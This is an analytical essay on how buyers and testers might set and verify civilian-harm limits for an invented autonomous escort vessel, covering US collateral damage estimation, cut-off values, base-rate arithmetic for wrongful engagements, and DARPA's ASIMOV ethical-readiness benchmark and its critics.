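Misidentification is harder to turn into a requirement because every sensor and lookout makes some mistakes, and the tester can only measure how often. US forces need positive identification before they attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the object is a legitimate military target. The definition includes no percentage, so the buyer has to supply one, and the escort's 1 in 1,000 is an attempt to do so.

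That rate depends on who counts as a civilian. *Civilian Casualties and the Law-Policy Conundrum* (Opinio Juris, 2017) makes the same point about official American casualty figures. Suppose a fisherman in the strait sells fuel to the attackers. The Pentagon told the journalist Charlie Savage in writing that people who provide support services to an armed group are non-combatants as long as they neither belong to it nor take a direct part in hostilities (Savage, *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*). By that standard, disabling the fisherman's boat would be a wrongful engagement. A buyer who disagrees must say so before the trial.

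Precautions are mostly actions, so testers can check the log to see whether the system took them. For bombs and shells, the Joint Chiefs list five techniques, including a fuse that delays the explosion until the warhead is buried and an approach heading that throws fragments away from nearby houses. The escort's equivalents might be to warn first, to try the propeller-fouling line before the gun, and to fire only when there is open water behind the target. It is harder to test whether a precaution was "feasible". A warning is feasible when the attacker is three minutes from a freighter but may not be when it is 20 seconds away. The commander can settle this by requiring a warning whenever the escort has at least 60 seconds (also an invented figure), and the tester can then stage some attacks that allow more time than that and some that allow less.

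### Collateral damage estimates and cut-off values

A collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the harm an attack would do to civilians and civilian objects. The Joint Chiefs' 2009 instruction reduces the American method to five questions. Is this a legitimate target? Are any protected people or objects within the area the weapon would affect? Would another weapon or method reduce the harm and still achieve the objective? If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure? Would those casualties be excessive, and does a more senior commander have to decide?

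Analysts work through up to five levels. At each level, they draw a hazard area around the target, with a radius that allows for the weapon's effects and aiming error. If nothing protected lies inside, the estimate is "low" and they stop. Otherwise, it is "high" and they go to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon, fuse or direction of attack usually shrink the area. For the first three levels, the tolerated risk at the edge of the area is a less than 10% chance that someone standing in the open is seriously wounded. For the fourth, the limit is less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings.

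At the fifth level, analysts estimate casualties from tables of how many people occupy each 1,000 square feet of a type of building by day, by night and during special events. For example, a hypothetical power station supplies both a base and a town. Its control building covers 4,000 square feet, and the table lists 2 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 0.5 at night. Because the station also serves civilians, the method counts everyone inside as a civilian casualty. The estimate is therefore 8 civilian casualties by day and 2 at night, if nobody else is in the hazard area.

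Analysts then compared the total with a casualty cut-off value set in the rules of engagement. Adams (2017) describes this as the maximum number of possible civilian and non-combatant casualties per target within a decision-maker's authority. With a cut-off of 5, the local commander could approve the power station strike at night but would have to refer a daytime strike to a higher authority. The cut-off therefore determined who could approve a strike but did not cap the harm it could do. French doctrine is similarly permissive. The French forces' joint centre for doctrine (CICDE, 2014) presents estimation as a tool to support decisions "rather than a restrictive framework".

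In June 2021, Defense Daily traced the history of cut-off values, largely from the recollections of Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer. On the first day of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, a drone crew watched the Taliban leader Mullah Omar get into his car. A military lawyer objected that the four people around him might be civilians, and Omar drove away. US Central Command then held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. The Pentagon dropped cut-off values in 2018 because, a spokesman said, it "did not find them to be either effective or useful".

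Critics of that decision argued that having a number at least makes commanders think about civilians they can't see. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to better outcomes for civilians, although the article doesn't give the evidence. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who advises the Dutch group PAX, said that nobody compared predicted deaths with actual ones, and that his own estimates for Iraq in 2003 had relied on old census figures. If he is right, the dispute about the cut-off matters less than it seems, because a strict limit gives civilians little protection when the estimates are bad.

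The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that the method assumes the weapon works and the crew delivers it as planned. It also excludes secondary explosions and people whose presence nobody could predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. In Mosul on 17 March 2017, for example, a US bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building. More than 100 civilians died, and the officer who approved the strike hadn't known they were there.

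Two other omissions matter more for the escort. First, the method doesn't require an estimate for direct-fire guns, including the .50-calibre machine gun that a small vessel might well carry, and the 2009 version excludes non-lethal weapons such as a propeller-fouling line. Second, the method assumes that the target has already been identified correctly. If analysts mistake a fishing boat for an attacker, they won't count its crew as civilians. According to the 2009 instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification, so an accurate forecast of blast and fragments wouldn't address the most common cause. The escort's buyer can adopt the practice of estimating and referring, but needs a separate limit on mistaken identity.

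### The state of American policy

The Pentagon was building an organisation that might have helped with civilian-harm limits. In August 2022, it published a plan with 133 actions to reduce and respond to civilian harm, and in December 2023 it issued a standing policy, Instruction 3000.17. By February 2025, it had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026). That month, the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which gave commands expertise and analysis.

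The defence secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work had already stopped. The Army ended funding for a shared database of civilian-harm incidents that was due to open in October 2025. The steering committee had not met since December 2024. The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to a report that The Intercept (2026) obtained. Two defence officials confirmed in July that it was still nine. Crow and Warren, members of Congress who wrote to the defence secretary, cite press reports that about 90% of the mission has gone.

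The policy and the federal laws that require it and the centre remain in force. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with the policy, which Stars and Stripes (2026) reported as a possible breach of federal law. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* describes it as an outright violation, a stronger claim than the inspector general's. The Joint Staff disputed several findings but supplied no further evidence. The under secretary for policy said reviews were under way and rejected the need for a compliance plan.

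For testers, the database may be the worst loss, because standardised incident reports could have helped show how human crews make mistakes. The inspector general also found that commands still need common standards for positive identification. Buyers who need a definition or a baseline may have to produce it without the department's help.

### Per boat, per engagement or per mission

The choice of denominator can make the same vessel look excellent or dangerous. Suppose the invented escort recognises 95% of hostile boats and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. Out of 1,000 boats, it engages 19 of the 20 hostile boats and about 10 of the 980 civilian ones. About 34% of its engagements are wrongful, because civilian boats outnumber hostile ones by 49 to 1 and even a small share of them is a lot of boats. In general:

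> wrongful share of engagements = (civilian boats × error rate) ÷ (civilian boats × error rate + hostile boats × recognition rate)

The table applies this to several cases. All the numbers are invented, and the escort recognises 95% of hostile boats throughout.

| Hostile boats per 1,000 met | Civilian boats wrongly engaged | Hostile boats engaged | Civilian boats engaged | Wrongful share of engagements |
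|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 100 | 19 | 9.8 | 34% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,000 (the limit) | 19 | 0.98 | 5% |
| 20 | 1 in 5,100 | 19 | 0.19 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 (the limit) | 1.9 | 1.0 | 34% |
| 500 | 1 in 100 | 475 | 5 | 1% |

A buyer who wanted at most 1% of engagements to be wrongful would need an error rate of about 1 in 5,100, roughly five times stricter than the stated limit. The last two rows show why a limit on the share of wrongful engagements is risky on its own. If attackers become ten times rarer, that share rises from 5% to 34%, although the vessel hasn't changed. And in a trial where half the boats are hostile, a vessel with ten times the error rate allowed by the stated limit would have a share of almost exactly 1%. Testers could easily pass such a vessel, because they like to stage plenty of attackers to avoid dull and expensive trials.

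A limit per encounter is better for an acceptance test because it depends much less on the mix of boats. But the requirement must define an encounter. If a trawler passes the escort three times in an afternoon, counting three encounters instead of one makes the rate look lower. The buyer might count each boat once per transit, however often it comes back.

The commander will care more about the risk per mission than the risk per boat. At the stated limit of one wrongful engagement per thousand civilian boats, a transit that passes 50 of them has about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful engagement, if errors are independent (1 − 0.999^50). Over 980 civilian boats, the chance is about 62%. A hundred 50-boat transits would pass 5,000 civilian boats, with about five wrongful engagements expected. The limit is the same in each case, but people may react differently when it is stated as five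 wrongful engagements in a hundred transits rather than one in a thousand boats.

The contract could therefore set the limit per encounter, and the test report could also give the share of engagements and the risk per transit for the mix of boats the commander expects. All three rates count a ferry with 200 passengers the same as a skiff with two, however many people are hurt, so the buyer may want a separate, much stricter limit for large passenger vessels.

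### Outcomes and conduct

A civilian-harm limit can apply to outcomes, meaning the harm done, or to conduct, meaning what the system did with the information it had. The two can give different results. More than 100 people died in the Mosul strike, but the commander's decision to approve it may have been reasonable given what he knew. The investigating officer found that he would have refused had he known about the civilians. Conversely, if the escort fires at a fishing boat and misses, nobody is hurt, but no sensible buyer would count that as a success. The escort's limit therefore counts uses of force against civilian boats rather than casualties.

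Testers in a trial can check outcomes exactly because they know who is aboard each boat, but in war that knowledge is often missing. In May 2026, the top US commander in the war with Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). By then, the Pentagon had announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in the city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. An outcome limit for a fielded system needs people and money to find out what happened, because otherwise a lack of reported harm may only mean that no one investigated.

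A limit can also miss harm that a system causes through another unit's weapons. The Department of War's casualty report, for example, covers only harm from US-operated weapons. Suppose the escort wrongly reports a fishing boat as hostile and an allied patrol craft sinks it. A limit that covers only harm from the escort's own weapons would leave out the sinking, though the escort's mistake caused it. The buyer can close this gap by counting the escort's false reports to other units as well as its shots.

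Conduct limits, which set what the escort must do every time, are easier to check after fielding than outcome limits, because the log records whether it consulted the no-strike list, gave a warning and waited for permission. But the escort could do all of this and still shoot the wrong boat, so the buyer also needs an outcome limit on how often that may happen.

### Where the number could come from

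An obvious standard is that the escort should make no more mistakes than the crewed patrol boat it replaces, but the official documents don't show how many mistakes crews make. The Joint Chiefs' remark about misidentification is based on "recent operational feedback" and gives no rate. Calculating a rate per encounter would also require the number of civilians the crews looked at and left alone, which casualty reports don't include.

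There is just as little evidence on the accuracy of estimates. According to Garlasco, the ground investigations in Afghanistan that could have checked them stopped in 2015. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that it wasn't practical to isolate one tool's effect from everything else that causes casualties. Larry Lewis of CNA, a research group that works for the US military, disagreed and said such statistics were practical and necessary because predicted and actual damage differed. Checking a forecast against what happened is simpler because it doesn't require isolating the cause, though the spokesman has a point about the difficulty of isolating a tool's effect on casualties.

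The escort's buyer can measure a human baseline by testing crews in the same encounters as the vessel. If the crews wrongly engage 3 of 980 civilian boats, the invented limit is about three times stricter than human performance, although three mistakes are too few for a firm estimate. Crews in a trial are also more alert than crews in the fourth month of a deployment. Matching the average crew may not be good enough, because every copy of the escort runs the same software, so a flaw that makes it mistake one type of trawler for an attacker will appear on every vessel.

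Existing weapons are a less useful guide. The 10% and 1% thresholds in the estimation method apply to a weapon's effects on people and buildings near a valid target, so nobody can convert them into a tolerable rate of mistaken identity. The guns most like the escort's don't require an estimate. The checklist by Stumborg and colleagues is more useful. It includes whether the military advantage of autonomy, possibly including less collateral damage, is commensurate with the added risk. For the escort, this means comparing it with a crewed patrol boat and with sending the convoy unguarded.

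The number is a political choice. The American cut-off went from 30 in one war to zero for most targets in another, without any comparable change in the law of war. It also varied by target. Gersten recalled a value of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Human performance can show what is achievable, but not how many mistakes are acceptable. Whoever signs the escort's limit should see it stated as five wrongful engagements in 5,000 civilian boats, alongside the crews' results, and be willing to defend it afterwards.

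### Testing around proportionality

The 1 in 1,000 limit covers mistaken identity, so it doesn't apply to a fisherman hurt when the escort fires at a real attacker beside him. The attacker is a lawful target, and the legal issue is whether the expected civilian harm is, in the words of Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

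Many lawyers and officers think no threshold can settle whether civilian harm is excessive. Harm to civilians and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage depends on the wider campaign. For example, stopping a boat that threatens an escorted freighter matters more if the freighter carries a garrison's only ammunition. A fixed limit can therefore be too strict or too loose. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, pointed out to Defense Daily that a strike can be lawful even when the attacker is nearly certain that civilians will die. Killing four civilians to destroy a nearly worthless target could be excessive even if the limit is five.

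*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 articles on autonomous weapons and reported that no practical method could mimic the qualitative judgement that civilian-harm limits require, and that attempts to turn rules of engagement and humanitarian law into software had mostly failed because of their complexity. The search ended with 2023, so it could have missed a newer method. Even with a better program, someone would still have to decide how much weight to give a fisherman's life against a cargo.

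A test can check the information that goes into the judgement, and whether the system passes the decision to a person when it should, without doing the weighing itself. The American method already works roughly this way, since analysts estimate the harm and refer the case upwards if the estimate exceeds their commander's authority. For the escort, testers can measure whether it counts the people at risk correctly, asks a person for a decision when the count passes the commander's threshold, and holds fire until someone answers.

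A useful test scene would put captive fishermen aboard an attacking boat. Under the 2009 instruction, civilians forced to act as shields keep their protection, and analysts treat people of unknown status the same way. If the escort detects three people on deck and can't tell whether they are attackers or captives, it should count three civilians and refer the case to the operator. The tester should record undercounts and overcounts separately, because an overcount takes up the operator's time, while an undercount can mean the operator never hears about the case.

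Referral can also become a formality. Gersten recalled that when he asked General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, for permission to exceed the cut-off, Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he saw best. This is one officer's memory, and the requests may all have been justified. The trial should include requests that experienced officers agree the operator ought to refuse, because if every request deserves approval, the results can't show whether the operator is weighing them.

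If the escort vessel requests human approval only when more than two bystanders are at risk, the commander has already decided that stopping any attacker is worth endangering two people. This is a proportionality judgement made once for a whole class of attacks. It may be defensible when the class is narrow, such as boats attacking a convoy inside a marked area, because the military advantage is similar each time. It would be much harder to defend for a vessel that might meet any kind of target. Requiring approval whenever any bystander is at risk leaves every such decision to a person, but attackers who notice the delay will have a reason to carry a civilian aboard.

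## DARPA's attempt at a benchmark for ethical difficulty and readiness

The invented escort needed eight criteria to cover one order for one vessel, and a buyer with a different vessel would have to start again. In January 2024, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, asked companies and universities for more general measures. *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) called for benchmarks, or standard tests with comparable scores, to measure how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform in it. The program does not build weapons or fund new autonomous systems or algorithms. It is unrelated to Google DeepMind's robot-safety benchmark of the same name, which *ARC* (2026) describes.

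The two measures should be read together because a clean record means little unless the reader knows how hard the test was. Suppose the escort meets 1,000 civilian boats in daylight, none near an attacker, and fires at none of them. A rival vessel meets 1,000 at dusk, many right beside attackers, and fires at two. The rival may well be the better vessel, but a buyer who compared only failures would choose the escort.

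DARPA picked autonomous weapons because it considered them the hardest case for such a benchmark. These weapons face a hostile opponent, have little information, and operate under guidelines that DARPA described as leaving "no room for error". DARPA cited Directive 3000.09 for this standard, but the directive asks for "sufficient confidence".

### Reference, Instance and Approach

ASIMOV borrows the terms Reference, Instance and Approach from software architecture. The Reference is the set of ethical requirements, tests and scoring rules for autonomous weapons, an Instance is a specific scenario, and an Approach is the software that has to handle it. DARPA explains the terms by comparison with the US National Electrical Code, which covers wiring of every kind. For someone wiring a factory, the Reference is the parts of the code that apply to factories, an Instance is a particular safety problem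 in the factory, and an Approach is the procedure for dealing with it.

In the escort example, an attacker running in among the fishing boats would be an Instance, and the escort's control software would be an Approach. Another maker's software would be a second Approach to the same Instance. The Reference should produce one difficulty rating for the scenario and a separate performance score for each maker's software. DARPA limited the first Instances to finding targets on the ground, so a fight between boats would have had to come later.

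DARPA planned two 12-month phases. In the first, the teams would test their References in simulation, on scenarios they chose and existing software they could inspect. In the second, they would use harder scenarios, such as enemies pretending to be protected persons, and DARPA might collect real sensor data to compare with the simulated scenes. A government team would evaluate the References independently, and an outside group would advise on ethical, legal and societal implications.

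### From principles to observables

Each Reference starts from the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which require that it be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The teams split each principle into key attributes, and each attribute into "values, actions, and behaviors". Under "responsible", for example, DARPA lists the attribute "exercise care" and the behaviour that the operators and the system took due care for the scenario. That behaviour is hardly easier to measure than the principle. DARPA's examples under "equitable" and "traceable" describe what developers did, such as taking steps against bias and using auditable methods. A simulated battle can't show whether developers did these things, so a tester would have to read the development records.

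The principles also overlap. DARPA's example of a reliable system is one designed to disengage when it misbehaves, but *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reproduces definitions that put this ability under "governable". A vessel that failed to stop could therefore lose marks for either reliability or governability, depending on whose definitions were used.

The observables come below the behaviours and are what a tester can extract from the scenario or the software. DARPA's partial list has three groups. The last column applies them to the invented escort.

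| Group | DARPA's examples | What testers might record for the escort |
|---|---|---|
| Target sensing | Search, detection, identification, classification, recognition, messages received in flight | Whether it labels a trawler as civilian |
| Context reasoning | Clutter, line of sight, no-strike list, keep-out zones, people, property, weather, proximity, the weapon's effect radius and angle | Distance from the attacker to the nearest fishing boat |
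| Engagement reasoning | Commander's intent, rules of engagement, accuracy of identification, collateral damage estimate, proportional force, alternatives, prediction of unintended consequences, ability to disengage or switch targets, chain of evidence | Whether it considers blocking the attacker with its hull before it fires |

This list includes commander's intent alongside identification accuracy, but a tester can't read intent from a log in the same way as accuracy. DARPA calls adherence to intent a key facet of the programme but leaves the teams to work out how to observe it. They have much to work out, since a vessel could pass all eight criteria for the escort's two-sentence order and still cut the fishermen's nets.

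Testers can't see many of the observables from outside the software. DARPA therefore wants "test ports", points at which testers can extract both a decision and the information behind it. Suppose the escort fires at a fishing boat. One port gives the label it assigned to the boat, another the number of people it counted on deck, and a third the alternatives it considered. A "hostile" label would mean that the escort failed to recognise the boat, while a "civilian" label would mean that it recognised the boat and fired anyway, a different and probably worse failure. DARPA wants to score the ethical decision separately from the technical one, and hopes that testers will one day be able to count ethical false positives and false negatives as they now count classification errors.

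Ports work only if the software has intermediate steps to expose. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and firing commands may never produce a label or a count of people. DARPA accepts that future systems may have to be at least "gray box", or partly open to inspection. The escort's buyer would therefore need to write the ports into the contract, because adding them to a finished vessel could require rebuilding its software.

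The scores feed into autonomy readiness levels (ARLs). DARPA modelled these on the technology readiness levels of the 1970s, which engineers use to describe how mature a technology is. A system would get a level for each principle, such as "Responsible ARL5" or "Equitable ARL8". DARPA required each team to propose how many levels there would be, what each one meant and how to score it, so "ARL5" can mean different things for different teams.

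### Coverage, repeatability and compactness

DARPA set three metrics for judging the benchmarks themselves, with an invented example of each.

| Metric | DARPA's example | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The benchmark measures 800 of 1,000 scenarios: 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | 30 of 50 near-identical scenarios get the same scores: 60% | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | 100 inputs cut to 40: 2.5 | None | To be decided |

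DARPA counts a scenario toward a benchmark's coverage if the benchmark measures it "correctly, or without outputting an error". Under the second criterion, a program that returned a number for every scenario would have 100% coverage, even if the numbers were absurd. Coverage also depends on the list of conditions, which DARPA left to the user community and expected to exceed 100. It can't detect gaps in that list, so ignoring fishing nets doesn't lower a benchmark's coverage if nobody lists them. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) makes the general objection that "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure".

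Repeatability has a more serious ambiguity. In DARPA's worked example, it means how many near-identical scenarios get the same scores, but in the table of metrics, it means how often the benchmark returns the correct level. Suppose a benchmark gives readiness level 6 to 48 of 50 near-identical scenarios, and the correct level is 3. It has 96% agreement, enough for phase 2, but at most 4% correctness. A benchmark that gave every scenario level 6 would have 100% agreement. Measuring correctness is more useful, but it requires someone to know the correct level, and experts may disagree about it.

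Agreement between scores on similar scenarios can be the wrong result. The escort's criteria require it to stop an attacker 101 metres from a fishing boat, but to hold fire or ask the operator at 99 metres. An escort that fires in both of these nearly identical scenarios has done well in the first and badly in the second. High agreement might mean that the benchmark is insensitive to this difference. Teams could avoid this by varying only details that shouldn't affect the decision, and testing separately whether the score changes when it should.

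A team scores well on compactness by cutting the inputs its benchmark needs while keeping 90% of the coverage it achieved in phase 1. If that coverage was 80%, the team would need to keep only 72%, well below the phase 2 coverage target of 95%. DARPA's example seems to use a third standard, since it refers simply to "90% Coverage". DARPA also asked teams to calculate an "impact factor" for each observable, and the natural ones to drop are those that rarely change a score. Teams could therefore cut observables that matter only in rare events. In a strait full of fishing boats, for example, the number of passengers aboard a vessel would affect few encounters, but it would matter if the escort met a ferry.

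### A 95% target and a limit of 1 in 1,000

The 95% targets apply to the benchmark, so they don't mean a weapon may fail 5% of the time. But the benchmark's own errors limit how small a failure rate it can detect.

Suppose a benchmark judges whether the escort acted wrongfully in each of 1,000 encounters with civilian boats, and 95% of its judgements are right, whichever way the truth lies. An escort exactly at the invented limit makes one wrongful engagement. The benchmark will probably catch it, but will also flag about 50 of the 999 acceptable encounters:

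> 1 × 0.95 + 999 × 0.05 ≈ 51 flags

An escort ten times worse makes 10 wrongful engagements:

> 10 × 0.95 + 990 × 0.05 = 59 flags

Chance typically moves such counts up or down by about 7, so the flags barely separate a vessel at the limit from one the buyer should reject. Subtracting the expected false alarms would help only if testers knew the benchmark's error rate very precisely. If that rate were 5.8% instead of 5%, the better vessel would also get about 59 flags. Scoring every encounter five times and taking the majority would cut a 5% error to about 0.1% if the errors were independent, but the same software scoring the same log will tend to repeat its mistakes.

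Coverage of 95% adds to the problem because it leaves about 50 scenarios in every 1,000 unscored, and the system could fail any number of these. The unscored scenarios may well be the hardest, since a benchmark is least likely to be able to score unusual ones.

A benchmark this accurate could still save a lot of work, because people could review the 50 or 60 flagged encounters instead of all 1,000 and expect to miss only about one wrongful engagement in 20. It would also expose large faults quickly, but it could not certify on its own that the escort is within its limit.

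### The teams' methods

In December 2024, DARPA named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX's research centre, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (DARPA, 2024). CoVar, a Virginia company, had an $8 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024).

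CoVar (2024) is developing GEARS (Gauging Ethical Autonomous Reliable Systems), which it says will define "a new mathematics of ethics". GEARS represents both the scenario and the commander's intent as knowledge graphs, which are networks of things and the relations between them. In the escort example, a graph might link an attacker to a fishing boat by "is within 100 metres of", and the fishing fleet to the order by "must not side with the attackers". CoVar plans to derive a rating of each scenario's ethical challenge from its graph, but its announcement doesn't include a formula. It could plausibly count the places where two parts of the order require incompatible actions. This would help find hard cases, but wouldn't show how much each conflict mattered.

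*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, came from a collaboration between Lockheed Martin researchers and two university roboticists. It also uses a graph, but this one is an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. The top claim is that the weapon acts ethically, and the researchers break it down through the five principles until they reach claims small enough for observables to support. They combine the scenario's difficulty and the weapon's capability on paper, both fixed before any simulation, with the weapon's behaviour during the simulated runs. In their example, a drone finds an enemy convoy inside its permitted zone, with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south.

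The readiness level is a number with an optional letter. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. The letters mark abilities beyond what the law requires, such as A for deliberately trying to reduce civilian harm. Giving illegal uses a zero is a good idea, provided strengths elsewhere can't offset it. The higher numbers are harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't explain what it would mean for an attack to be 20% better than the legal minimum.

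Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are building a framework called RESPECT, in which a language model helps generate scenarios and makes them harder step by step. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same team, chooses test scenarios with Bayesian experimental design, which uses earlier results to pick the next informative test. The method combines objective measurements with stakeholders' value judgements, and the researchers report that it did best in two applications. Saab says that stressing scenarios in small steps "helps autonomous systems learn". That should worry a tester, because if developers train the escort on the same scenarios later used to judge it, a high score may show only that it has seen them before.

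The University of New South Wales (UNSW) leads a project with Arizona State University called "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". According to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025), the team includes ethicists, lawyers, psychologists and engineers. A related UNSW paper shows the importance of how several ethical measures are combined into one. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, acknowledge a Pentagon subcontract but don't name ASIMOV. They assume that each attribute can already be measured, and ask how much weight to give it when no human can judge every simulated run.

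Their example uses synthetic data for a weapon in two operational settings. The weapon scores 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality in the first setting, and 8 and 10 in the second. One method gives the attributes weights of 0.54 and 0.46, so the first setting has the higher total, 9.94 to 8.92. Another method applies weights of 0.07 and 0.93 to the same scores, and the second setting has the higher total, 9.86 to 4.77.

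The reasoning behind the weights is a bigger problem than the reversal. The three researchers give less weight to an attribute that varies little between scenarios, because it does little to distinguish them. They explicitly apply this to casualties that stay high in every military scenario. That makes sense for choosing between two plans with equally high casualties, but as an acceptance rule it would make civilian deaths count for less the more consistently a weapon caused them. The method that gave proportionality 93% of the weight doesn't solve this problem. It increases an attribute's weight when the simulated figures differ from an expert's prior estimate, so the 93% reflects that difference, not a judgement that proportionality matters 13 times as much.

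### The Kitware team's drone

The fullest published trial comes from Diller and colleagues, a group that includes Kitware. Their work is almost certainly part of ASIMOV. They acknowledge DARPA funding without naming the programme, but their principles, readiness levels and test ports match those of ASIMOV, and Duality AI (2025) says its simulator serves both Kitware and CoVar on the programme.

The researchers split the five principles into 43 key attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables. A language model turns a written scenario into settings for the simulator, and other software generates thousands of variations. For each observable, a table converts the conditions into difficulty ratings from 0 to 100. For spotting vehicles from a drone, the conditions are rain, fog, altitude and hours from solar noon. The researchers use the lowest of these ratings as the difficulty of the whole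 scenario, so that a pass doesn't earn more credit than the easiest condition justifies.

This avoids giving systems too much credit, but it is an odd way to measure difficulty. Under the team's example table, a drone looking for vehicles from the highest altitude, in the thickest fog and the worst light, would get a difficulty rating of only 10 if it wasn't raining. The table also measures visibility rather than the difficulty of the ethical decision. An attacking boat with captive fishermen aboard at noon would pose a much harder ethical problem than fog over an empty sea. The team can test the software's reasoning separately from its vision by feeding it perfect detections. Users can also add their own factors, such as the presence of captives, but someone would still have to decide how to rate them.

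The scoring method can also raise a system's score when it fails a test, as the team's own example shows. An attribute depends on three observables with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and the score is the lowest difficulty among the observables passed. In the first run, the system passes all three and scores 30. In the second, it fails the easiest one, which is then left out of the calculation, and the score rises to 50. The team also reports the share of observables passed, which falls from 100% to about 67%. Averaged over the two runs, the system gets a readiness score of 40 with 83% "confidence". Diller and colleagues chose this method to keep successes and failures separate. Anyone who reads both numbers will notice the failure, but a procurement summary that quoted only the readiness score would show an improvement.

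The group tried the method on a simulated quadcopter that searches an area for military targets, such as a mobile radar, and reports them. They tested the drone in 215 set-ups at 12 levels of difficulty, varying its direction of approach, how well the targets were hidden, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were. The drone distinguished civilians from enemies well and completed most of its missions. But it often marked targets that were close to bystanders, even in easy set-ups, and the researchers concluded that it should not be deployed where bystanders are likely.

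The separate scores are the most useful part of the result, because an average across those attributes could easily have hidden this failure. The failure was an obvious one, though, since the paper's conditions for engaging a target include detection confidence, several viewpoints and consistent labels, but nothing about people nearby. The trial shows that the method can expose a large gap in a simple system, but not whether it would catch a rare mistake in a good one. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that breaking down the principles takes a lot of expert labour, and that simulation can't measure some things, such as whether a hardware kill switch works.

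### Results so far

The paper reports no coverage or repeatability figure, and none from any team had appeared publicly by December 2026. The common Reference that DARPA planned to assemble from the best parts of the teams' work after phase 1 hadn't appeared either. Without it, the teams' readiness levels can't be compared. Kitware's 40 and a Lockheed Martin "1A" are on different scales, so the escort's buyer couldn't use them to tell whether one vessel was more ready than another.

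The programme's fate is also unclear. The New Republic reported a budget of $5 million for 2024, with $22 million planned for 2025. If both phases ran on time, the first contracts would have finished around the end of 2026. In January 2026, DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, still listed only aims and didn't mention a second phase. DARPA promised in December 2024 that the work would be public and the tools open to the world, but in its original announcement it had expected to require contractors to get permission before publishing. Phase 2 may never have begun, it may be continuing without publicity, or the results may be awaiting release. Failure wouldn't be unusual, since a former DARPA director estimated that 85 to 90% of the agency's projects fail.

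### The dispute about scoring ethics

DARPA mainly argues that people have debated the ethics of robots since Isaac Asimov's stories of the 1940s without producing anything an independent tester can verify. A common measure would give developers, testers and commanders a shared language. T. J. Klausutis, the programme's manager, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. This is a good reason to run the experiment, but only if DARPA publishes the results, because an unpublished failure can't settle the question for anyone outside the agency.

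Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thinks the idea is mistaken from the start. He told the magazine that ethics "isn't quantitative", because people build moral character over a lifetime by making poor decisions and learning from them. His objection is persuasive against any claim that a high score makes a machine moral, but less so against counting how often the escort fires at fishermen, which requires no theory of character. It applies more to the difficulty ratings and combined scores, which put numbers on the dilemmas themselves. When Akay and colleagues changed the weights, the preferred setting also changed, and no one could tell from the data which weights were right.

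Others worry about who sets the standard. A philosopher from a rejected team pointed out to The New Republic that DARPA was paying Raytheon, now part of RTX, to work out the ethics of weapons Raytheon would make. Asaro replied that contractors set the ethical terms for their own weapons anyway. If so, a published benchmark would at least open those terms to criticism. DARPA relies on government evaluators and outside advisers to restrain the contractors, but the public can't judge how well they do so without seeing their findings.

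A score may also make weapons easier to adopt. In its announcement, DARPA compares its benchmark to the standards that preceded the spread of Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, and expects similar standards to bring wider acceptance of autonomy. Critics see this as a danger in the current political climate. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) objects that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 prioritises faster adoption and "apparently removed" a requirement for appropriate human judgement over force. A programme under pressure to field a weapon would have an incentive to quote a good readiness level and omit the conditions attached to it.

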